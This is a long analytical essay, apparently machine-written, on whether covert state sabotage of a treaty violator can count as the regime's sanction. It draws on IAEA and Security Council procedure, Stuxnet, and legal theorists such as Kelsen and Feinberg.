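# Can deniable sabotage by one state count as a treaty regime's sanction?

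## How treaties are enforced, and where deniable sabotage comes in

A treaty that bans or limits a dangerous technology needs a way to deal with a member that breaks it. The members usually give this task to shared bodies. An inspection agency checks what each member is doing, a board of member governments decides whether a member has broken the rules, and a higher political body may then act. The treaty, these bodies and their procedures together make up a treaty regime. A sanction is a burden imposed on a state, in the regime's name, for a breach. Economic sanctions such as trade bans are the most familiar kind, but a regime can also suspend a member's rights or, in extreme cases, authorise force.

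In some of the best-known acts against suspected violators, somebody secretly damaged the suspect's equipment and no government ever claimed responsibility. Deniable sabotage is covert damage or disruption by a state that does not acknowledge it, whether or not others guess who did it. It burdens the suspect much as a sanction would. Whether it can ever be a sanction is harder to say, and the answer depends on how enforcement normally works.

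### From the inspector to the Security Council

The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In Article II, its central commitment, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or accept them from anyone else (Roscini, *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, 2014). Article III requires the same states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

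Two other documents, the agency's founding Statute and the UN Charter, set out the procedure for a breach. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board's decision is the finding of breach, which is a decision by the body entitled to make it that a state has violated its obligations. The finding concerns safeguards, so a state can be in non-compliance for failing to account for its uranium even if no one has established that it is building a bomb.

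The IAEA has a few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties hurt only a state that values the agency's help, and none of them involves damaging anything. The Statute mentions sabotage as one of the hazards from which the agency must protect the nuclear material it holds.

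Stronger measures have to come from the Security Council. In *Chapter V* of the United Nations Charter, members agree that the Council acts on their behalf in matters of peace and security, and they promise to carry out its decisions. *Chapter VII* of the Charter sets out the Council's enforcement powers. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has to reach its own view on this, even when it has a report from the IAEA. It can then choose measures without armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If it considers that these would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade.

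Article 48 lets the Council have its decisions carried out by all UN members or only some of them, so an act can be the regime's even when one state acts alone. The Council can be the act's owner, who answers for it and gives its reasons, while a single government is the perpetrator, who carries it out. The two are connected by a mandate, which is permission or instruction from the regime's deciding body to act against the violator.

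The process has gone all the way from an IAEA report to Security Council sanctions at least once. In 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities, and when Iran did not, the Council passed a series of resolutions imposing sanctions.

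### Where the chain jams

On paper, the early steps leave little room for choice. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the Statute uses "shall" at each stage, so inspectors, the Director General and the Board all have a duty to report. But the Board is made up of governments, which have to vote on whether non-compliance has occurred. By 2022 there had been only six cases.

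The bigger obstacle is the veto. A Security Council resolution on any matter of substance needs nine votes out of fifteen, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

On 9 September 2026, for example, the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against, and said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision "lacks a legal basis". Sources disagree about when the Board made the underlying finding. The Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026, after Iran had shut inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the September resolution cites a finding of 12 June 2025, along with a separate resolution of June 2026 about Iran's uranium stocks. The resolution's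 own wording is probably the better guide, which would put the finding before the bombing.

Eight days after the Board's vote, the Council considered a United States draft to keep alive the panel of experts that monitors the existing sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it, Russia and China vetoed it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). Since 2022, every veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the Assembly cannot override the result. In that debate, reported in Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China blamed the impasse on the United States, which had left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and then struck Iran twice during negotiations. The Council took up the Board's referral of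 Iran, the first in twenty years, on 27 October. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Al-Monitor, described the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any sanctions.

The vetoes reflected a disagreement about whether the Council still had a role in dealing with Iran. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, Kitsell (2025), Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, said on behalf of four Western governments that six earlier resolutions were back in force. The Russian delegation told the Council that the underlying resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on the issue was over, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On the Western view, therefore, two governments are shielding a violator and the regime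 has failed to enforce its rules, while on the Russian and Chinese view the regime has declined to act, which its rules allow.

A state that takes the first view, and fears the suspect's programme, may be tempted to act alone. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* treats covert attacks on nuclear programmes as a third option, which governments consider when diplomacy is not working and war seems unwise. In this account, the attacks are a unilateral fallback for states that doubt the regime's effectiveness. The most prominent examples are the cyberattacks, explosions at Iranian facilities and killings of nuclear scientists, going back to 2007, that observers attribute to Israel. Horschig finds no major growth in such operations since the first atomic bombs, only early signs of a trend. The paper's definition includes "state-sanctioned" force, but this means only that the attacking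 government approved the force, not that the treaty regime imposed it as a penalty.

### Sabotage, covert action and deniability

People use the word sabotage for anything from arson to misfiled paperwork. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, reviewed the literature of several disciplines to find what the cases have in common, and define sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction here means the ordinary trouble every organisation has, such as faulty parts, delays and distrust between colleagues. The saboteur gets inside the system and makes the trouble worse. This can harm the target more than the broken machines do, because staff start to doubt their equipment and one another, and the hunt for a culprit takes time.

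Covert action differs from sabotage, although the two often go together. In covert action, the responsible government disclaims its part. United States law, which Rovner and colleagues quote, applies the term to activities abroad in which the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. That covers secret propaganda and the secret funding of political parties as well as explosions. Since a government can also commit sabotage and then acknowledge it, the term "deniable sabotage" refers only to sabotage that is also covert action.

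The target of a clandestine operation notices nothing wrong, while the target of a covert one may see the damage but cannot determine who caused it. Sabotage typically requires clandestine access, since a warned defender would block it, and then produces effects that somebody notices.

Deniability comes in degrees. At one extreme, the victim does not know there was an attack and blames the breakdown on bad luck or bad workmanship. In other cases the victim knows it was sabotage but not who did it, or nearly everyone suspects the same government but nobody can prove it. At the other extreme is the open secret, where the perpetrator wants to be recognised. Rovner and colleagues give the example of a golden pager that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave Donald Trump in February 2025, some months after booby-trapped pagers had exploded in the hands of members of the Lebanese group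 Hezbollah. Victims sometimes keep quiet about who attacked them, because naming the attacker may create public pressure to retaliate when they would rather not, and silence lets them study the attacker's methods while they repair their defences.

An open secret is not an acknowledgement, which is a public statement by a state or body that it was responsible for the act. A state or body that only hints at responsibility can withdraw the hint, and it has not committed itself to giving reasons.

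### Stuxnet

The usual example of deniable sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine) whose apparent target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Such plants pass uranium gas through centrifuges, tall cylinders with fast-spinning rotors, to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. Natanz's control computers normally had no internet connection, so the worm presumably came in on laptops and USB drives.

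According to Roscini, one component of the malware changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors, causing vibrations or distortions strong enough to destroy the machines. The other recorded the plant's readings during normal operation and played them back to the operators, so their screens showed nothing wrong while the centrifuges were failing. Roscini calls it the first known malicious software designed to cause physical damage through the control system of a country's critical infrastructure. An early version was circulating by 2007. The main attacks came in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010, and the affair became public in September 2010.

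The extent of the damage the worm did is still disputed. Arquilla, in *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?*, says it disabled perhaps as many as a thousand centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Roscini is more cautious. The IAEA did report that Iran stopped feeding uranium into a significant number of centrifuges while the worm was active, but centrifuges also break down on their own, and it is unclear how many of the losses were due to the code. A confidential study that circulated in US national laboratories estimated that the attack delayed Iran's programme by one to two years. Any such estimate relies on a guess about what Iran would otherwise have achieved, so it deserves less confidence than the count of idle machines. Arquilla thinks the attack gained some time for negotiation, but also notes that Iran afterwards quadrupled the number of centrifuges it had installed.

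Suspicion fell early on the United States and Israel. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the worm was part of a programme called Olympic Games, which began in 2006 under President George W. Bush with Israeli cooperation and which President Obama expanded. Roscini knew of that report but still judged the evidence "at best circumstantial". Neither government has officially admitted responsibility, and scholars have remained cautious. In 2017 Arquilla called the American and Israeli role "alleged", and in 2025 Rovner and colleagues used the same word for the sabotage of Iran's programme. In the previous section's terms, Stuxnet began as a breakdown without an obvious cause and became close to an open secret.

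### The question, and five tests

Suppose a driver parks illegally and a neighbour lets down the car's tyres overnight. Nobody would call this a parking fine, even though the driver has suffered for the offence and may well park elsewhere in future. A fine comes from the authority that makes and applies the parking rules, and it is still a fine even if it is too small to change anyone's habits.

The question about deniable sabotage is likewise whether the act can be the regime's act, which is separate from whether it is lawful, effective or wise. Horschig observes that dozens of Security Council resolutions failed to halt the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, but they were still the regime's sanctions. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's programme by a year or two, but that doesn't establish in whose name it was carried out. A government that recalls its ambassador over a treaty breach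 acts lawfully, but on its own account. A reader may be glad that somebody slowed Iran's centrifuges and still conclude that the regime had no part in it. The same question would arise under any agreement to limit advanced AI if its members came to suspect one another of cheating.

An act of sabotage has to pass five tests to count as the regime's own:

- Breach: the body entitled to decide has found that the accused state, the one said to have broken the treaty, really did so.
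- Mandate: the regime's deciding body has permitted or instructed someone to act against that state.
- Lawful form: the act stays within what international law allows, either under the mandate or as a countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another stop or repair a breach).
- Recognisable meaning: the accused state and the other members can tell that the damage is a response to the breach.
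- Someone who answers for it: a state or body acknowledges the act and gives its reasons.

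## What would make an act the regime's own

The five tests, which no treaty lists, come from older arguments about what separates a punishment from an injury and why states defer to an international body. Some of those arguments are more favorable to a state that carries out sabotage alone than one might expect, so this section starts with them.

### Enforcement without a police force

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) observed that the law forbids people to take one another's lives, freedom and property by force, and enforces this ban by threatening to do the same to offenders. A jailer and a kidnapper, for example, both lock somebody in a room. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen argued that authorisation distinguishes legal punishment from the force the law forbids. For him, a sanction is coercion against someone who has broken the rules, carried out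 by a person whom the legal order designates and in the manner it lays down. That person acts as an organ of the community.

This definition doesn't mention courts or police, so it is useful to a defender of sabotage. Kelsen (1948), in *Collective Security and Collective Self-Defense Under the Charter of the United Nations*, applied the same reasoning to states. General international law has no police, so it leaves each state to protect its own rights. If one state violates another's rights, the injured state may respond with reprisals (harmful acts in response to a wrong) or war. Kelsen concluded that these acts are sanctions if they respond to a violation of the law and the law authorises them. The UN Charter now rules out most wars of this kind, but the reasoning applies equally to smaller reprisals.

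Kelsen compared international law with early societies that had customs but no courts, where the victim's relatives enforced the custom by taking revenge in a feud (Edwards, 2025, *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*). On this view, relatives who burn down the offender's barn are acting for the community, even though nobody sent them. The French jurist Georges Scelle had a similar idea, which he called *dédoublement fonctionnel*, or role splitting. He argued that when national officials act internationally, they also act as members of an international government. A general can hold a national post and an international one at the same time.

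Suppose a member of the NPT is building a bomb, a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes any response, and a neighbouring state secretly wrecks the centrifuges. For Kelsen, a rule against theft stays valid even when a thief escapes punishment. Likewise, the veto leaves the ban on nuclear weapons in force. The neighbour has reacted to a real violation when the Security Council could not act, so it looks like an organ of the community in Kelsen's sense. This is probably the strongest argument for counting deniable sabotage as a sanction, and it doesn't depend on whether the sabotage works.

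A sanction requires a real wrong. If the accused state had no weapons programme, the neighbour that sabotaged it has damaged an innocent state's property and is, by Kelsen's own definition, the offender. Feuding families have no good way to settle this, because each judges its own case. States set up an inspection agency and a board largely to avoid that problem. A member that relies on its own intelligence may turn out to be right, but it can't claim to speak for the regime when it has bypassed the body that the members chose to decide. The breach test therefore requires a finding by that body, not just a breach.

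The argument also depends on the law authorising the reaction, and Kelsen offers a way to check this, which is to keep asking why something is lawful. Holding a prisoner is lawful because a judge ordered it, the order is valid because a criminal statute provides for it, and the statute is valid because the legislature passed it in the way the constitution prescribes. One can test an act of sabotage the same way. If a Security Council resolution authorised it, the resolution's authority comes from the Charter, which the members accepted. If the act rests on the general right of an injured state to take reprisals, that right comes from customary international law. This justification may also be valid, but it doesn't involve the treaty's own bodies, so the act would be a sanction of international law at large, carried out by one state on its own account. If the only justification is that the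 bomb would have been dangerous, it fails, since for Kelsen a fact can never by itself make a norm valid.

Where members of a treaty regime have agreed to act through common bodies, a state that punishes a breach on its own is acting outside those bodies unless it has a mandate. Kelsen contrasted this kind of self-help with collective security, in which the reaction to a violation becomes a collective action. Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, describes the Council as having a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, apart from self-defence. A defender could fairly argue that a reprisal for breaching a treaty enforces it, since the treaty is itself part of international law, but that doesn't make the reprisal the regime's own act.

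Edwards's history gives another reason not to take the comparison with feuds too far. Kelsen thought international law would outgrow self-help and develop courts and central enforcement, as national law had. In the 1930s he supported this view with a biological theory, since discredited, that an embryo repeats the evolution of its species. In 1942 he acknowledged that he had chosen his interpretation of international law partly to strengthen the tendencies it described. Using Kelsen to justify bypassing a working board therefore conflicts with the purpose of his argument, although that conflict doesn't refute his definition of a sanction.

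It is harder to settle whether Kelsen's argument also needs openness. The definition doesn't mention it, but Kelsen remarked that believers who see a sinner's illness as divine punishment never see it as an act of the social group. The damage from Stuxnet was much like that illness in its early phase, when the machines seemed to be failing on their own. Nobody in Iran could have taken the damage for an act of the treaty's members, because nobody there knew that someone was causing it.

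Kelsen's account of revenge, as Edwards sets it out, gives only mixed support to the idea that a sanction must be open. Revenge is partly preventive, since it strikes at a cause of the harm to make the harm less likely to recur. Secret sabotage can do this, because a broken centrifuge can't enrich uranium, whoever broke it. But revenge also humiliates offenders by putting them in the victim's place, which seems to require that they connect the blow with their offence. On balance, Kelsen's theory requires only that somebody could trace the act back to the community's authority, and a sealed order in a safe would be enough for that. An argument that sanctions must be open therefore needs some other basis.

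### Condemnation, notice and exclusion

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg asked how punishment differs from other ways of making people worse off. A prisoner and a patient in quarantine both lose their freedom, but only the prisoner is condemned. Feinberg argued that punishment combines hard treatment with public disapproval, expressed by the punishing authority or by the people in whose name it acts. If he is right, an unexplained harm can't be a punishment, because it doesn't express disapproval of anyone.

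Feinberg illustrated the point with a case involving states. A military pilot from one country fires on another country's aircraft over international waters, and the second country demands that the first punish the pilot. By punishing the pilot, the first government disavows the attack. If it instead secretly arranges for the pilot to die in a car crash, he suffers more than a court would have imposed, but the second country receives no disavowal because it hears only that he died in a crash.

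Feinberg distinguished punishments from mere penalties, such as parking tickets, which carry little or no condemnation. A treaty regime's sanctions may be more like parking tickets, since a regime may well want to penalise a breach without denouncing anyone. If so, they needn't express anything, which weakens the argument. But even a parking ticket identifies the offence and the authority that issued it. A driver who finds money missing from a bank account, with no explanation, will reasonably assume that it was stolen. So a sanction needs at least notice, even if it doesn't need condemnation, and the test of recognisable meaning requires only notice.

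A government hit by deniable sabotage can't easily tell whether the damage is a response to its breach, which would stop if the breach stopped, or part of a rivalry that would continue anyway. The damage gives the government a reason to comply only in the first case. A defender of sabotage might say that a government can guess why its centrifuges are exploding if it has ignored years of complaints about them. But it can guess only that somebody dislikes the programme, not whether complying would end the damage.

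In *Outcasting* (2011), the American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that a legal system can count as law without having its own police. Many systems rely on what they call outcasting, which means shutting a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland had courts but no executive, so a court would declare somebody an outlaw and leave enforcement to other people. The World Trade Organization works in a similar way today. Its dispute bodies decide whether a member has broken the rules. The organisation does not withdraw trade concessions from the offender itself, but it can allow the injured member to do so.

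This supports an important part of Kelsen's argument. A single state can carry out a regime's sanction with its own means and in its own interest, so the fact that treaty bodies employ no saboteurs doesn't rule out sabotage as a sanction. But outcasting is hard to do in secret. Members who don't know that a state is an outcast will go on trading with it, and a state that doesn't know why it has lost its privileges can't earn them back. Sabotage also differs from outcasting because it destroys something the accused state already has, rather than withholding something the other members provide. A regime's power to outcast doesn't automatically include a power to sabotage, so even after somebody has given a mandate, it remains an open question whether sabotage is a lawful form of sanction.

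### Why approval by the members matters

Governments often go to great trouble to get the Security Council's approval, even those strong enough to act without it. The political scientist Inis Claude argued in the 1960s that giving or refusing this approval, which he called collective legitimization, was one of the UN's main political functions. Why would anybody value the approval of Council members, who have little expertise as judges and vote as their governments tell them to?

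In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, Voeten (2005) argues that governments and citizens mostly want reassurance about an intervention's consequences, rather than an independent opinion on whether it is right. Other states would like to stop a very powerful state, in practice the United States, from going too far, but none of them wants to resist alone, and they may disagree about what counts as too far. The Council's decision gives them a focal point, an option that each settles on because it expects the others to do the same. When the Council approves an operation, states can assume that it stays within the limit and that others will tolerate it.

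Voeten wrote about open uses of force, but extending the theory to sabotage seems a small step. Sabotage that nobody admits to never comes before the Council for a decision. Every member might privately be pleased about the broken centrifuges and still not know what the others would accept next time, or from whom. Under Voeten's theory, an excellent legal case can't substitute for a Council vote, but a political bargain among the members would be enough, whatever its legal merits.

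The saboteur might consult a few friendly governments in advance. That could reassure those governments, and it would be something like approval. But it would not reassure the members who weren't consulted, or the citizens whom Voeten also has in mind. Secrecy alone is not the problem, because the Council also does much of its bargaining in private. But the Council then votes, and everyone can see the result.

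Hurd gives more weight to what states believe. He treats legitimacy as an actor's belief that an institution has a right to be obeyed, whether or not the institution is morally good. One audience may hold this belief while another does not. The Council has few ways of forcing states to comply, so it depends on members being willing to send troops and honour embargoes. A state responds to the Council's authority when it defers because it accepts the Council's right to decide. Giving up centrifuges because they keep breaking does not require that acceptance, and the breakages give the state no reason to listen to the Council about anything else.

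Hurd's theory is harder to test than Voeten's because, as he concedes, nobody can measure legitimacy directly. He infers it from whether states take an institution for granted, use its language and work through its channels, but states might do all of these things for other reasons. Under both theories, though for different reasons, an authoritative act requires a decision that the members can see and attribute to the body that made it.

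Hurd also explains why a mandate can't replace a finding of breach. When the Council identifies a threat to the peace, it makes a political judgement without finding that anyone has acted illegally. In 1945 some negotiators wanted the Charter to let the Council intervene in response to violations of international law, but they lost. In 2011 the Council told Libya's government to comply with its legal obligations, but it authorised military action on the ground that the situation threatened international peace. A Council measure could therefore be valid without being a penalty for breaking a treaty. For it to be a penalty, somebody must also establish the breach, which in the nuclear case is the job of the IAEA Board.

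It is easiest to see why someone must answer for a regime's acts when the regime gets something wrong. The Security Council put a Saudi man named Kadi on a list of people whose assets governments had to freeze, and the European Union froze his. In the account that Hurd draws on, the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's regulation because Kadi had received no hearing, no disclosure of the reasons and no judicial review. The lack of reasons made the sanction a bad one, but it was still the Council's, and Kadi knew which institutions were responsible and could take one of them to court. Libya did something similar in the 1990s, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. It couldn't sue the Council at the International Court of Justice, so it sued the United States and the United Kingdom, which had pressed for the sanctions. A state whose machines are destroyed by deniable sabotage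 has no such option unless it can prove who did it.

### Three senses of "the regime's sanction"

People who argue about whether sabotage was "the regime's sanction" may mean that the regime ordered it, that the regime adopted it afterwards, or merely that it served the regime's purpose. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

An act is the regime's in the ordered sense if the deciding body instructed or permitted it beforehand, though even this leaves room for dispute. *Until What?*, a 1991 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, asks whether the Gulf War of 1990–1991 was an enforcement action by the Security Council or a campaign of collective self-defence that the Council approved and encouraged. The article treats this as an extremely practical question, since the answer affects who directs the fighting, who decides when it ends and what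 the settlement contains. The same would be true of sabotage under a mandate. A regime that can call off the operation once the accused state complies has a much stronger claim to own the act than one that gave permission and then lost control.

The adopted sense covers acts that began without permission but that the regime later took over as its own. Kelsen's later work offers some support for this. Mitchell, in *International Law as a Coercive Order* (2019), traces how Kelsen changed his mind about the basic norm of international law, the assumption from which all its other rules get their force. Kelsen first took the norm to be that states must keep their agreements, but by 1945 he took it to be that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. Mitchell argues that he changed his mind mainly because enforcement against states was hard to justify, and applies the later theory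 to the trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo, which punished people for aggressive war even though it was doubtful that this was a crime when they waged it. If custom is the foundation, later practice can justify a sanction that was illegal at the time. Mitchell thinks this is realistic but also potentially troubling, because it lets the most powerful states change the rules by breaking them.

Hurd gives a milder example. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and in 1945 the great powers told other states that an abstention would count as a veto. Then a Soviet delegate walked out of an early meeting, and the remaining members took decisions without him. Over time the Council came to accept that an abstention does not block a decision, and hardly anyone now objects. Regimes can evidently accept irregular acts after the fact, so we can't rule out that sabotage without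 a prior mandate could become the regime's own.

But the tribunals gave their judgments in public, and everyone at the meeting could see that the Soviet delegate had left, so the other states knew what they were accepting. To adopt an act of sabotage, the regime's deciding body would have to say that the damage was a response to the breach and that the body now endorses the sabotage. The sabotage would then no longer be wholly deniable, even if the saboteur stayed anonymous. Silence isn't enough, because members who say nothing about an unexplained explosion may approve of it, fear the likely culprit, or not know what happened.

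Finally, an act does not become the regime's sanction just by serving the regime's purpose. People sometimes argue that Stuxnet enforced the NPT, because the treaty exists to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and Stuxnet delayed a programme that might have led to them. They then conclude that Stuxnet was one of the treaty's sanctions, since whatever enforces a treaty is one of its sanctions. But "enforced" changes meaning during this argument. At first it means that the act produced a result the treaty's members wanted, and by the end it means that the act was theirs.

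An earthquake under Natanz or a well-paid job offer to Iran's best centrifuge engineer would also have delayed the programme, but neither would have been a sanction under the NPT. Kelsen's distinction between validity and efficacy helps to explain why. A legal order has to be effective on the whole, or its rules eventually stop being valid, but Kelsen held that effectiveness is a condition of validity and not the reason for it. Someone could fairly argue that a treaty nobody enforces is in danger and that sabotage might help to preserve it, but helping to preserve a legal order doesn't give a state authority to act on its behalf.

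Critics of sabotage make the same mistake in reverse if they conclude that, because Iran later expanded its enrichment plant, Stuxnet can't have been the regime's sanction. When two people disagree about a case like this, it helps if each says "ordered", "adopted" or "useful" instead of "the regime's". Often they agree that nobody ordered or adopted the act and disagree only about whether it was useful.

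### The hooded executioner

The requirement of openness may still seem too strong, since states have good reasons to hide how they got into an enemy's plant and who did the work. But an old-fashioned execution, which none of these theorists discusses, suggests that a sanction doesn't have to reveal all of this.

A court tries a prisoner in public, finds the prisoner guilty and reads out the sentence. On the appointed day, an executioner carries it out, wearing a hood so that the crowd and the prisoner's family won't know who it is. The court owns the act because it gave the reasons and will answer any complaint, while the executioner is only the perpetrator. Everything that Feinberg, Voeten and Hurd give us reason to want in the open is public. Only the executioner's name is hidden, and none of their arguments requires its disclosure.

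Suppose instead that a stranger in the same kind of hood slips into the cell the night before the execution and kills the prisoner. The prisoner is just as guilty and was already sentenced to die, but the killing is still murder because the court didn't send the stranger. A state that sabotages a proven violator without a mandate is in the same position. Even if the finding of breach is sound, it doesn't make the sabotage the regime's act.

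In a harder variant, the court sends the killer under a sealed order and announces the next morning that the prisoner died of a fever. Anyone who can read the order can trace Kelsen's full chain of authority, and it would be strange to deny that the court killed the prisoner. But the court hasn't punished the prisoner in any sense that the public or the family could recognise, and it has lied to them about the death. The killing therefore seems to be the court's act but not its sentence. Likewise, if a treaty body secretly ordered sabotage and then denied it, the damage would be the regime's doing, but it wouldn't be a sanction because the regime had concealed its role.

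People can know who carried out an act without knowing who authorised it. For example, soldiers whom everybody recognises might close down a factory and refuse to say on whose orders. Stuxnet has become somewhat like this, since the likely perpetrators are fairly well known but nobody has come forward to defend the damage as a response to a breach. Journalists can reveal who carried out an act, but that doesn't give it the authority of a court.

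Hiding an executioner's identity under a hood is risky because anybody can wear one. It works only if the court knows who the executioner is, can stop the execution if new evidence turns up, and accepts responsibility if the wrong person is killed. A treaty body that claimed an act of sabotage as its own while hiding the saboteur would likewise need to know who the saboteur was, be able to stop the operation, and answer for damage beyond the intended target. It is far from clear that governments would trust a treaty body with that much information about their covert operations.

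## Was there a finding of breach and a mandate?

Iran is the best case for the first two tests, because the IAEA Board and the Security Council both took formal decisions about its nuclear programme and the dates of the main sabotage are fairly well known. The Board had found Iran in breach years before Stuxnet damaged any centrifuges, but neither body ever authorised anyone to damage them. Lawyers and governments have sometimes argued that something else can take the place of such authorisation, but their arguments support a state that acts openly much more strongly than one that hides its role.

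### What the Board found, and when

The Board first found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions (IAEA, 2005). In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the Board declared that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. Iran had not reported some of its nuclear material, what it did with that material, or where it processed and stored it, and had concealed all this until October 2003. The Board also noted Iran's good progress in correcting the breaches. It put off the report to the Security Council, saying only that it would decide the timing and content later.

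On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Council, with 27 votes in favour, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against, and five abstentions (IAEA, 2006). Russia and China, which had abstained in September, now voted in favour, as the Arms Control Association noted at the time. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, wrote to the Council the same day, listing the steps the Board required of Iran and enclosing the file. Annan (2006) passed this on in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*. ElBaradei's letter contained no new judgement, so the finding still rested on the September resolution. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) likewise describes the Board as finding non-compliance in September and then twice deferring the report.

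Nearly twenty years later, on 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, in a resolution passed by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board based this on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. It separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It again postponed the report, this time until September 2026.

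The Board merely recalled this finding in a further resolution in June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which confirms that the finding was made in 2025.

Here are the decisions beside the better-known acts of reported sabotage:

| Date | Decision by the Board or the Council | Reported sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance | |
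| February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Council | |
| July–December 2006 | Council orders Iran to suspend enrichment, then imposes its first sanctions | Olympic Games programme begins at some point in 2006 |
| 2007–2008 | Council adds sanctions | Early version of Stuxnet in circulation by 2007 |
| June 2009–May 2010 | | Main waves of Stuxnet |
| 9 June 2010 | Council adopts resolution 1929, with wider sanctions | |
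| December 2015 | Board closes its file on Iran's past activities | |
| 19 June 2020 | Board calls on Iran to cooperate | |
| 2 July 2020 | | Explosion at a centrifuge workshop at Natanz |
| April 2021 | | Explosion cuts the power at Natanz |
| 12 June 2025 | Board finds non-compliance again | |

The order of events in the Stuxnet case favors the view that the sabotage was a sanction. Iran was found in breach, the Security Council took up the case, Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, and then the centrifuges broke.

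The later explosions are much harder to defend. Thirteen days before the one in July 2020, the Board passed a resolution that asked for cooperation but made no finding of non-compliance, although the timing may make the explosion look like a response. A saboteur in 2020 would have had to rely on the 2005 finding and explain why it still counted after the Board had closed the matter.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 finding, according to The Express Tribune. Israel announced the attack, so it wasn't deniable sabotage, but it shows that there can be a recent, valid finding of breach without anyone having a mandate.

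Iran rejects the findings themselves. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of material. But hiding material from the inspectors is a breach even if the state diverts none of it. Najafi argued more persuasively that Iran could not offer inspectors safe access to bombed sites during a war, citing the rules of treaty law on impossibility and changed circumstances. That argument, however, concerns Iran's conduct after the bombing, and the Board had already made its finding by then.

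In a prominent legal study, Roscini argued that a state acting in the IAEA's interest would arguably need the agency to have established non-compliance first, and wrote that this "has not occurred with regard to Iran". The Board's resolution of September 2005 directly contradicts that statement. Roscini cites the referral of February 2006 but not the earlier resolution, and may have overlooked it. Perhaps Roscini meant that the inspectors had never proved diversion, but that would be a different claim. Distinguishing the agency from its Board wouldn't make the statement correct either, because the Board is the body with authority to carry out the agency's functions, as Langenbach explains in a brief on the 2005 resolution.

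The correction affects the first test, because Stuxnet would fail it on Roscini's version of events. Roscini's wider conclusion that the operation was unlawful depends less on this point, since it also rests on several other grounds.

### Three kinds of breach

People often say that Iran "violated the NPT", and this can refer to any of three things.

The Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, a 1974 treaty with the IAEA. Lawyers disagree about whether this also breached the NPT. Roscini reads Article III of the NPT as obliging a state only to conclude a safeguards agreement, so a state that breaks its agreement has wronged the IAEA but not necessarily the NPT's other parties. Other lawyers think the duty to accept safeguards includes a duty to comply with them, which seems the more natural reading.

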